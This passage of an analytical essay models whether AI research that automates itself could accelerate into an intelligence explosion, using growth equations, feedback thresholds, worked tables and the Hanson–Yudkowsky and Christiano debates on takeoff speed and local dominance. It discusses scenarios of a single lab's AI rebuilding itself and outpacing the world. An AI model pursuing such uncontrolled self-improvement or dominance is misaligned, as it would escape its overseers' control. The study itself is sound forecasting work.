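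Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of *A* as *L*^λ divided by *A*^β, so more researchers raise it and past progress lowers it. Every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it by about 29 per cent if β is 0.5.

With a fixed human workforce, *L* is constant, so any β above zero makes each doubling take longer than the last, as the critics say.

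Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *A* doubles, an AI worker needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. The workforce therefore grows in proportion to *A*. Ord writes this as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute available to run AI researchers, and he notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

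d*A*/d*t* = *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

The value of β is the same as before, so each discovery is as hard for the AI as it was for the engineers. But the exponent on *A* has risen by λ, because past progress now adds workers as well as making discoveries harder. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As *A* improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is greater. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in this model is therefore λ = β, or a return to research (*r* = λ/β) of 1.

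The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* reaches the same threshold less formally. It sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of an AI's software. The AI keeps doubling at a steady pace if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before. Growth slows if difficulty rises by more than that from tier to tier, and speeds up if it rises by less. This matches the Jones equation when λ is 1, meaning that twice as much labour gets twice as much done.

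### Two cases over ten doublings

The equation gives very different results for plausible-looking values of β. Throughout the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, so the AI workforce starts as productive as the human one. Ten doublings multiply *A* by about a thousand.

| β | Researchers | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fixed human staff | 23 years | about 75 years |
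| 0.5 | AI | 6.4 months | about 7.5 years |
| 1 | fixed human staff | 512 years | about 1,020 years |
| 1 | AI | 12 years | about 47 years |

If β is 0.5, switching from people to AI makes progress speed up instead of slow down, even though discoveries are no easier to make. If β is 1, progress slows down whether people or AI do the work.

Each doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers. At β = 0.5, completing the next doubling in the same time requires only 1.78 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. At β = 1, it requires 3.17 times as many, so the next doubling takes longer.

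The critics are right that replacing human engineers with AI does not change how quickly the problems get harder. But it does not follow that progress must slow, because the number of workers then depends on progress too. Yudkowsky's side would also be wrong to infer that progress must accelerate just because better AI builds better AI. Both AI rows include that loop, and in the one with β = 1 each doubling takes about 32 per cent longer than the last. Which row describes AI research depends on *r*, which is 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 0.6 at β = 1.

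Newman suggests watching whether AI progress depends on exponentially growing investment, and would count such dependence as evidence against a take-off. However, a company relying on human researchers would need to expand its staff by 78 per cent for every doubling of *A* at β = 0.5, even though AI labour would produce an acceleration at that value. Growing research budgets therefore show only that β is above zero. Testing for a threshold requires comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast *A* grows.

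Compounding may also be slow. In every row, the total time scales with the first doubling. If that took ten years instead of one, AI labour at β = 0.5 would need 75 years for ten doublings, as long as a fixed human staff whose first doubling took one year. *Why AI may not foom* describes even slower growth in a hypothetical AI that arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research, and is exactly as able as all the world's AI researchers together. It adds one year's worth of research per year to a stock of 80, a rate of about 1.3 per cent, and takes more than half a century to double. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each year of past research added equally to quality. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that *A* has recently doubled about every nine months suggests a much faster start.

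Growth that fades can still be very fast. Newman's rough guess in 2023 was that human-level AI might multiply the AI research workforce by 100. At λ = 0.6, a workforce 100 times as large makes discoveries about 16 times as fast. If all those workers arrived at once, the first doubling would take 23 days instead of a year. At β = 1, ten doublings would take about three years instead of 47, even though each would be slower than the one before.

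### Whether better AI acts like more researchers

Most of this depends on treating a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of staff. Lambert thinks doing so greatly overstates what extra AI workers can do. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so he doubts a company could usefully direct 10,000 of them at one problem. He describes a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can get more from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same difficulty.

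In the Jones equation, Lambert's argument amounts to a low λ. Newman appears to make a similar argument. He can imagine the hundredfold workforce doubling the pace of progress for several years, or merely maintaining the current pace. If difficulty stayed the same, doubling the pace with 100 times the labour would imply a λ of only about 0.15. That would put AI research below the threshold for any β above 0.15, though Newman's low figure also reflects increasingly difficult discoveries and a shortage of computing power for experiments.

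Work that AI cannot do is a separate limit. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of her time looking through code. A tool that made this instant would make her only about 5 per cent faster. In Newman's version, AI that can do half of all research tasks is roughly like doubling the staff, because people move to the tasks that remain. AI that can do 90 per cent of them is like having ten times the staff. Adding more AI workers would then help little, since people would still be doing the last tenth.

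Such a limit would slow the favourable case a good deal. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 as before, but AI labour stops helping once the effective workforce has grown tenfold, the first tenfold rise in *A* takes about three years. Growth then follows the curve for a fixed but much larger staff, and the ten doublings take about 25 years instead of 7.5. If AI learned to do 99 per cent of the tasks, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks, and both a constant share and a share of zero are assumptions.

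More efficient AI may also be no better at the work that matters. Lambert points out that researchers have long seen a gap between how well models score and how useful people find them. An AI might therefore improve its successor's scores but add little to its skill at research. He recalls that software for designing models automatically caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he did his job. He expects language models to do more than that software did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

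But the equation might also understate the effect of better AI, because it includes the number of copies and not any gain in their intelligence. Ord calls the process it describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent. Newman, despite his doubts, thinks that AI researchers far more capable than humans might learn more from each experiment, or predict from tests on small models how a large one will behave.

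Even a moderate gain in quality could change the answer. Suppose that each time *A* doubles, the AI workers also improve enough to quadruple the effective workforce instead of doubling it. The power of *A* becomes 1 + 2λ − β, which is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 1. The process that took 47 years and kept slowing down now speeds up and takes less than six years. No one knows whether quality and efficiency rise together in this way.

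Vinding's objection about hardware shortages is weaker against this version of the argument than against a general economic explosion, because the equation already assumes a fixed number of chips and the workforce grows as each chip supports more workers. The objection applies again if researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. Newman expects that a large number of AI researchers would then have more ideas than they could test. He also cites an estimate that staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them with cheap AI would free little money for chips.

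### Whether the returns stay constant

The worked cases keep λ and β the same across a thousandfold improvement. Economists use power laws of this kind because they are simple and flexible. With a constant β, growth can slow but never stop, however large β is. Ord calls this a by-product of the equation and notes that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. He adds that designs might run out of room for improvement, or AI systems might become too complex to improve further.

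One reason to expect β to rise is that intelligence may depend on many different components, as *Why AI may not foom* suggests. Improving one component would then do little for the whole, and a few that are hard to improve could hold back the rest. Newman expects an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then flattens.

A change in β would be hard to foresee. Suppose that λ is 0.6, and that β is 0.5 for the first five doublings and 1 after that. The first doubling takes 12 months and the fifth takes nine, so observers would see a clear acceleration. The sixth takes ten months and the tenth takes about two and a half years. Together, the ten doublings take about 12 years. Researchers could not have predicted the slowdown from the first four years unless they understood why discoveries had been easy. Ord argues more generally that returns over a limited period cannot show whether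 a process will explode.

Beta could also fall. Newman expects a series of S-curves, with rapid progress resuming whenever researchers find a way to give AI a new kind of ability, such as memory. Each new approach may bring its own supply of easy improvements, so extrapolating from the last, hardest improvements to an old method could be as misleading as extrapolating from the first, easiest ones. Lambert doubts that AI will find such approaches itself, because he expects it to be better at refining existing methods than at producing the next big shift.

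### Whether the scale creates the diminishing returns

Readers raised a further difficulty with Felten's argument soon after he published it. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent against them. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten grants that another scale, which he calls ExpElo, would give identical predictions. It uses the exponential of the Elo rating and compares players by ratio instead of by difference. Linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo, so the same game results fit either description.

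Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and they divide players into classes 200 points wide. A reader replied that we can only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but said that other tasks have natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition. Ord instead treats Elo as the logarithm of a player's strength, a more fundamental quantity that determines the odds of winning, and finds it unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially.

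Self-improvement depends on how much faster a better designer makes discoveries, and neither scale measures that. An AI designer whose Elo-like rating rises from 2,000 to 2,400 would work 20 per cent faster if its pace of discovery were proportional to its rating. It would work ten times as fast if its pace were proportional to its strength, measured as the odds of winning, because 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Felten's equation assumes something like the slower relationship, but the chess graph can't support that assumption because chess programs don't design their successors.

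His logarithm also makes the forecast depend on an arbitrary unit. The ten doublings took 490 years with a starting level of 100. If we call the same starting level a million and again assume the first doubling takes a year, they take about 740 years. Growth is close to linear either way, but a law of nature should not give different dates when only the unit changes.

Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of this trouble because it has a natural unit. AI labour at β = 0.5 completes its ten doublings in 7.5 years, whatever scale we plot them on. In the Jones equation, Felten's nearly linear growth would require the exponent on *A* to be close to zero even with AI labour. If λ is 0.6, β would have to be about 1.6. A fixed human staff that took a year to complete its first doubling would then need more than 30,000 years to complete ten. Difficulty could rise that steeply, but this is a much stronger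 claim than saying that research gets harder.

But *A* measures only part of what a researcher needs. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, particularly at tasks where no clean automatic test separates good answers from bad ones. Choosing which research question to pursue may be such a task. If AI stayed poor at it, *A* could keep rising while the useful workforce stopped growing with it.

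## Whether passing the designers' level makes a difference

The Jones equation has no term for the ability of the people who built the first AI, so nothing special happens in it when AI overtakes them. Popular accounts of self-improvement centre on that moment. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, for example, opens with a scenario in which an AI only slightly better than its makers at designing AI sets off the whole process. Whether a slight lead is enough depends on how much of its lead each designer passes on to the system it designs.

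### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument establishes only that each successor is better, not by how much. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, as stated in his 2012 reply to critics, is that for systems of some particular class, an increase of δ (delta) in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Chalmers lets δ be either a difference or a ratio, and the choice affects how quickly intelligence grows. If the designers score 100 and the first AI scores 101, the hundredth AI scores 200 with a constant difference and 270 with a constant ratio. He suggests a hundred times the human level as one possible mark of superintelligence. Reaching that level takes 9,900 generations with the constant difference and 463 with the constant ratio. With a ratio of 1.1, it takes 49.

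Chalmers argues that the thesis could be about programming ability instead of intelligence as a whole, if a better programmer can create proportionately better programmers. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it.

Some skills probably fail the test. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague doesn't obviously produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how far the process could go. An AI designer can change its successor's "brain", so the parody doesn't refute the thesis for AI, but it does show that the thesis needs evidence specific to AI design.

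Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. He thinks a 10 per cent gain might therefore lead to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. But the thesis is about designs that can design other systems, and Turing's computer could not. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that predictions of an explosion rest on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

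### A lead of 1 per cent

Suppose an AI is 1 per cent better than its designers, and each generation gains *k* times as much as the one before. The table gives the total gain as a percentage of the designers' level.

| Generations | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 | 9.3 | 25 | 98 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,160 |

At *k* = 0.9 the gains approach 10 per cent and never exceed it. At *k* = 1.1 they reach about 1,160 per cent after fifty generations, which take 25 years if each lasts six months and about one year if each lasts a week. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, because they differ by only two percentage points after five generations, or two and a half years at six months each.

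The right-hand column assumes more than the proportionality thesis does. *k* is 1 if each generation improves on the last by a constant amount, and 1.01 if it improves by a constant ratio. The constant ratio gives a total gain of 64 per cent after fifty generations.

The size of the initial lead matters much less than *k*. With *k* at 1.1, an AI that starts only 0.1 per cent ahead reaches the same 1,160 per cent about 24 generations later, so a slight lead is enough for the gains to keep growing if *k* is above 1. Even a large lead doesn't make up for a *k* well below 1. With *k* at 0.9, an AI that starts 10 per cent ahead never gets beyond twice its designers' level. The disagreement is about whether *k* changes when AI passes its designers, which the example doesn't show.

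### One system against a whole field

A company's AI would have to outperform the whole research field, of which the company's own staff are a small part. Suppose 10,000 people around the world do AI research with similar tools. One AI that is 1 per cent better than any of them adds about 0.01 per cent to the total effort. For a company with 100 of those researchers to match the other 9,900, its AI would have to make each of the 100 about a hundred times as productive, while the others' productivity stayed the same.

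Hanson has argued along these lines since 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with his imaginary company UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks the tools fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

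Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason why early wins should help an AI more than they help a human team. I think the reply makes most sense as a point about how much of the work can be sped up. Better ways of editing and finding documents speed up part of an engineer's day, but Engelbart's engineers still had to do the thinking. An AI that could think about design would speed up far more of the job.

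Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version, in which Hanson compares the lone AI that outgrows the world to a comic-book villain's plot. Hanson lists fifteen reasons for doubt, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who found that the works Hanson cites support him less strongly than his wording suggests. Another reason, that the high-level design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years, now looks weak. In a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky's counterexamples include the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

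In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky answers Hanson more fully. He argues that even if knowledge compounds, the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year, compared with 3 per cent for Australia's, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. An explosion would therefore be local if a few secretive projects had AIs too different to exchange improvements. If many similar AIs traded improvements freely, growth could still be explosive, but no single AI would leave the others behind.

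Yudkowsky leans towards the local version, mainly because he expects very high returns. In a deliberately extreme example, he imagines a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, leaving rivals no time to find it too. If capability doubles every four months, a seven-day lead gives a capability advantage of about 4 per cent, but if it doubles every day, the same lead gives a factor of 128. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a system that has only just passed its designers and is still improving at their pace. It weakens if growth becomes very fast, but Yudkowsky cannot assume fast growth without assuming much of what he wants to prove. He did concede that the shared version was conceivable, partly because open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms. In that version, a group of laboratories might even cross a threshold together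 that none could cross alone.

### Mediocre self-improvement before great

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, rejects the idea that passing the designers' level is a special moment, but for a different reason. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A mediocre self-improver should therefore come before a great one, and it will already be speeding up research. The acceleration would then be well under way by the time any AI passed its designers.

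As a test for the whole economy, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a prediction quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Although he argues against a fast take-off in the debate, he still gave it a probability of about one in three.

In a separate exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the idea to AI research. He said we could measure how well AI advances AI research without human input, and he expects that performance to improve continuously. He also expects that when AI takes over from people, it will at first keep improving at the same pace as before. If human researchers had been doubling algorithmic efficiency every nine months, the first doubling under AI would also take about nine months.

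In 2021, Yudkowsky replied to the argument about mediocre AI that simple models of feedback don't behave smoothly, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Mediocre self-improvement might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

We can check this by supplying each of two such piles with 100 fresh neutrons per generation. The first eventually levels off at 100,000 neutrons and the second grows without limit, so Yudkowsky is right about where they end up. But after 100 generations they contain about 9,500 and 10,500 neutrons, a small difference. Even after 693 generations, the second pile has only twice as many as the first. That many generations take less than a tenth of a second for prompt neutrons, but would take about thirteen years for AI systems that need a week to produce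 a successor.

A process that passes the threshold slowly therefore looks much as Christiano expects for a long time, unless its generations are very short. A sudden take-off would require *k* to jump well above 1. This could happen as in Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario, where a laboratory sets an AI to work on rebuilding itself, gets exciting results and gives it ten times the computing power. That increase is sudden even if the AI's ability has risen smoothly. If, as Christiano argues, weaker AI should already have attracted heavy investment, such a jump is less likely but still possible.

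### Copies, speed and the last human step

Passing the designers' level could also matter because an AI can be copied. A researcher who is 1 per cent better than her colleagues is still one person, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI as its chips allow. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that a team of AIs would never have to wait for its one overworked expert, because the company could copy it.

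The same essay suggests how small differences in ability might multiply into large differences in output. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as needed, and who takes twice as long over each step, takes four times as long overall. By that logic, an AI that is 1 per cent better at each of ten layers of a project would be about 10 per cent better at the project overall. Copying can have a more abrupt effect. A thousand copies of an AI that can't do a task may add nothing, but once the AI can do it, the company has a thousand workers for that task.

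But these jumps need not happen together. Second Thoughts expects AI to master the engineering tasks in its own development gradually rather than all in one generation, with the most complex and novel tasks perhaps coming last. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research, because much of the work is routine.

Speed could matter even if the proportionality thesis failed. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would work about 160 million times as fast, and he thinks it would be many levels beyond us even if its algorithms could hardly improve further.

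But under Amdahl's law, an AI can't deliver that kind of speed while it has to wait for people. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a research project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The AI's part takes 8 per cent of the original time and the human part takes 20 per cent, so the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent of the work, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. The table extends this to faster AI, assuming that the steps happen one after another and that the human steps never get faster.

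| Share of work done by AI | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The best case I can see for a special moment is the point when AI takes over the last of the work from people, and the strength of that case depends on how fast AI is by then. If AI is ten times as fast as people, handing over the last 1 per cent of the work raises the overall pace only from 9.2 to 10 times that of people working alone. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the same step raises it from 91 to 1,000 times. Until then, the human share also weakens the feedback. If people still do a fifth of the work, speeding up the AI from ten to 100 times as fast as people raises the overall pace only from 3.6 to 4.8 times, so each improvement does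 little to speed up the next.

The moment that matters here is when the AI takes over the last human step, which is different from when it passes its designers' level. An AI could be better than its designers on average and still depend on them for one step it does badly. It could also take over every step while slightly worse than they are, if it were fast and cheap enough to run.

Even if AI replaced the researchers, training a leading model would still take a lot of time and hardware, so the last slow step might not be human. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives one reason this wait might shrink, which is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. According to the paper, software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation, even with no additional hardware.

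### How capable the first self-improver must be

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion could start with a machine much less capable than the one Good described, which far surpasses every human at everything. He does not tie the start to the designers' level.

Yudkowsky reasons from natural selection, which produced human intelligence without foresight by testing an enormous number of organisms. An AI less intelligent than a human computer scientist might therefore improve itself by trying many more changes than people can and choosing them more efficiently than evolution does. Unlike evolution, it could use each improvement in its next search. His upper limit for the level required is the equivalent of John von Neumann, thinking faster and in more parallel copies than any previous group of AI designers. If such a system could not build something better than itself,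 people could not either. His median guess falls between these two levels. Chalmers agrees that the process could in principle begin below the human level, but he finds it unclear whether any less intelligent system has the necessary ability.

The 2013 report also describes a scenario in which parity would matter a great deal. Mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI might be similarly useless at improving itself until it could do computer science about as well as people. Until then, human researchers would have to make nearly all the improvements. A strict version of this scenario is unlikely, because AI now helps with its own development while still relying on people for other parts.

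Many AI systems have already passed some earlier limit on search or intelligence without setting off an explosion, but this record is weaker reassurance than it may seem. Yudkowsky applies Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Under this rule, after *n* failures, the next attempt has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. After twenty failures, the next system would have a chance of about 4.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the next twenty succeeds would be about 49 per cent. These figures depend on what we count as an attempt, and the rule leaves out what we know about how the systems work.

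### What partly automated research implies

Christiano's prediction about the order of events looks right so far. The partial automation that Sarma and colleagues found is a fair example of mediocre self-improvement, and it has lasted much longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested in 2021. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems are only assistants and that the month has not started yet. This would save his prediction but make it hard to test in advance.

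In Hanson's favour, the companies automating research are large, and they have been hiring staff and buying chips rather than relying on one hidden system. The evidence gives less support to his comparison with Engelbart, because a general model can help with programming, running experiments and analysing results, and so feeds back into more of the work than a mouse or a hypertext editor did.

On Yudkowsky's view, a moderate speed-up today is compatible with a much larger one later. A laboratory where AI did 80 per cent of the work would see at most a fivefold gain, however fast the AI became, and could not infer from this what would happen at 100 per cent. Laboratory measurements are therefore most useful if they track the human share of the work separately from the AI's speed. If the human share falls to zero while AI is only about ten times as fast as people, the overall pace rises smoothly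 towards ten times its original rate. A sharp jump becomes possible if people keep a small but essential share until AI is hundreds or thousands of times as fast at everything else.

A smooth rise could still leave little time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If AI research followed the same path and AI worked ten times as fast as people, the overall pace of research would rise smoothly from 1.2 times the human rate to ten times within those three years.

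## Formulas for when improvements reinforce each other

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how much AI adds to the work and how quickly the work gets harder. Two models from 2026 express this comparison as a number with a threshold at 1. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much further improvement a small improvement produces relative to its size, much as epidemiologists calculate how many people each patient infects. Cunningham and colleagues trace each feedback loop separately and add up their effects. In the simplest case, the two methods give the same formula.

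### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev models a whole research operation, including its people, chips and testing procedures, because an AI rarely improves anything by itself. He measures capability by how cheaply the operation can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the cost adds the same amount of capability.

Three quantities determine what a small improvement leads to:

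- The feedback gain, *a*, is how much the improvement would speed up research if the operation could make full use of it.
- The surviving share, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, training and release and comes back in a successor system.
- The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how much more difficult the next improvement becomes.

The reproduction number is χ*a*/σ. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement could make research 0.8 per cent faster, but only three-quarters of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 0.5 per cent harder. Research speeds up by 0.6 per cent and slows by 0.5 per cent, so the reproduction number is 1.2 and research ends up slightly faster. If only half the gain survived, the number would be 0.8 and research would end up slightly slower.

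The surviving share differs from autonomy. A laboratory with people involved at every stage can have a high share if its staff quickly check and adopt AI-written code, while a fully autonomous research agent can have a low one if most of its results fail testing. The share can also fall as the volume of work rises, because human reviewers and test machines have limited capacity. Much of the friction that Lambert describes would lower χ.

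### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram of arrows, each with an elasticity. In their baseline model, two loops affect algorithmic efficiency (*A*). One runs directly from *A* to the pace of discovery, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The other, which they call the core loop, runs from *A* to AI capability and then to the pace of discovery.

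The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the loops' strengths. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in *A* makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.75 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1.

If the total is 1.1, the laboratory adds 1.1 per cent more efficiency each month when *A* is 1 per cent higher. The monthly addition rises by a larger percentage than *A*, so the percentage growth rate rises. If the total is 0.9, the monthly addition still rises, but by a smaller percentage than *A*, so the percentage growth rate falls. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires a total above 1.

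This method avoids the problem with units in Felten's chess argument. Suppose someone stretches the capability scale so that a 1 per cent rise in *A* counts as an 8 per cent rise in capability. Each 1 per cent of capability then adds only 0.075 per cent to the pace of discovery, and the product is still 0.6. Researchers can therefore agree on the strength of the loop even if they disagree about how to measure capability.

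### Why the two thresholds are the same

In the Jones equation, the direct loop contributes 1 − β, because progress gets harder as *A* rises. When AI does all the research, the core loop contributes λ, because doubling *A* doubles the workforce. The total is 1 + λ − β, the same exponent on *A* as before, so the threshold is again *r* = 1, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research.

Burtsev's condition takes the same form if the logarithm of *A* is the measure of capability. This fits his definition as long as the cost of a task halves whenever *A* doubles. With *C* as the compute available to run AI researchers, the Jones equation becomes:

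d(ln *A*)/d*t* = *C*^λ × *A*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The term *A*^λ represents the feedback. A 1 per cent rise in *A* makes research λ per cent faster, so χ*a* equals λ. The term *A*^(−β) represents the hardening, so σ equals β. The reproduction number is therefore λ/β, which equals *r*.

Both examples above describe the case where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Burtsev's method gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition by dividing the core loop by 1 minus the direct loop, which gives the same result, 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2.

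The agreement helps check the algebra, but it is not evidence that AI research is near the threshold, because both models compare the same two effects and neither formula gives their sizes.

### How the threshold differs from the reactor's

A reactor's multiplication factor *k* and the return to research *r* both have a threshold at 1, but crossing it has different consequences.

| | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
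|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count, by *k*, with a steady supply of fresh neutrons | levels off | rises by a constant amount | grows exponentially |
| *A*, by *r*, with fixed chips and no human researchers | keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer | grows exponentially | grows ever faster, with each doubling shorter |

The outcomes differ because *k* describes how the number of neutrons changes, whereas *r* describes how a percentage lead changes. Suppose two laboratories, in which AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips, are identical except that one has a 1 per cent lead in *A*. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially in both and the lead stays at 1 per cent. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2, the lead grows to 2 per cent by the time *A* has doubled ten times. If β is 1, so that *r* is 0.6, the lead shrinks to about 0.06 per cent over the same ten doublings, which make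 both laboratories about a thousand times as efficient.

An AI's improvements could therefore compound at a constant percentage rate without passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Yudkowsky's "combustion" scenario, in which *k* is slightly above 1 and growth is exponential, corresponds to an *r* of exactly 1.

Passing the threshold need not produce a sudden change either. At an *r* of 1.2 and a β of 0.5, the growth rate rises by only 7 per cent each time *A* doubles. If λ and β are constant, any *r* above 1 sends *A* to infinity in finite time. This need not happen if the total elasticity varies. Ord gives an example in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of *A*, so the total elasticity falls towards 1 but always stays above it, and *A* remains finite at any finite time.

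### Below the threshold

Companies keep buying chips, and below the threshold this outside push determines the pace of progress.

If research effort grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into growing *r* times as fast. (Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and each doubling of *A* divides it by 2^β, so the two balance when *A* doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort.) When AI does the research, effort is compute multiplied by *A*, so its growth rate is that of compute plus that of *A*. Writing *c* for the growth rate of compute and *g* for that of *A*:

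*g* = *r* × (*c* + *g*), and therefore *g* = *c* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

Without feedback, *g* would be *r* × *c*. Feedback therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − *r*). The table shows how many times a year *A* doubles in the long run if compute doubles once a year.

| *r* | Doublings of *A* per year, no feedback | Doublings of *A* per year, with feedback | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
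| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 | 20 |

The multiplier comes from the same sum as the Chicago pile's plateau. Faster growth in compute raises *A*'s growth rate by a fraction *r* of that increase. The faster growth in *A* adds to research effort, which raises *A*'s growth rate by a further *r*², then *r*³, and so on. A constant supply of fresh neutrons produced a constant neutron count in the pile, but constant growth in compute produces a constant growth rate in *A*, so *A* itself keeps rising exponentially.

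Small errors in *r* matter a great deal near the threshold. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the long-run pace of progress, but the difference between those values would be hard to measure.

The growth rate also takes years to reach its new level, and an observer could easily mistake the transition for an explosion. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so that *r* is 0.8. A laboratory has been doubling its human research effort every year, and *A* has been doubling 0.8 times a year. Then an equally productive AI workforce takes over, running on a stock of chips that also doubles every year. After five years *A* doubles about 2.7 times a year, and after ten years about 3.8 times, close to its limit of four. The pace more than triples in the first five years, even though *r* stays below 1.

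The difference would show if the company stopped buying chips, because each doubling of *A* would then take 11 per cent longer than the one before. If the first of these doublings took three months, *A* would still increase a thousandfold in about four years.

### What moves a laboratory across the threshold

Burtsev concludes that no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold. The reproduction number compares how strongly research responds to better AI with how quickly research gets harder, and neither depends directly on how clever the AI is. A modest system whose improvements quickly reach its successor could therefore be above the threshold, while a brilliant system that has to wait months for experiments could be below it. This supports the view that an AI becoming smarter than its designers is not in itself a turning point.

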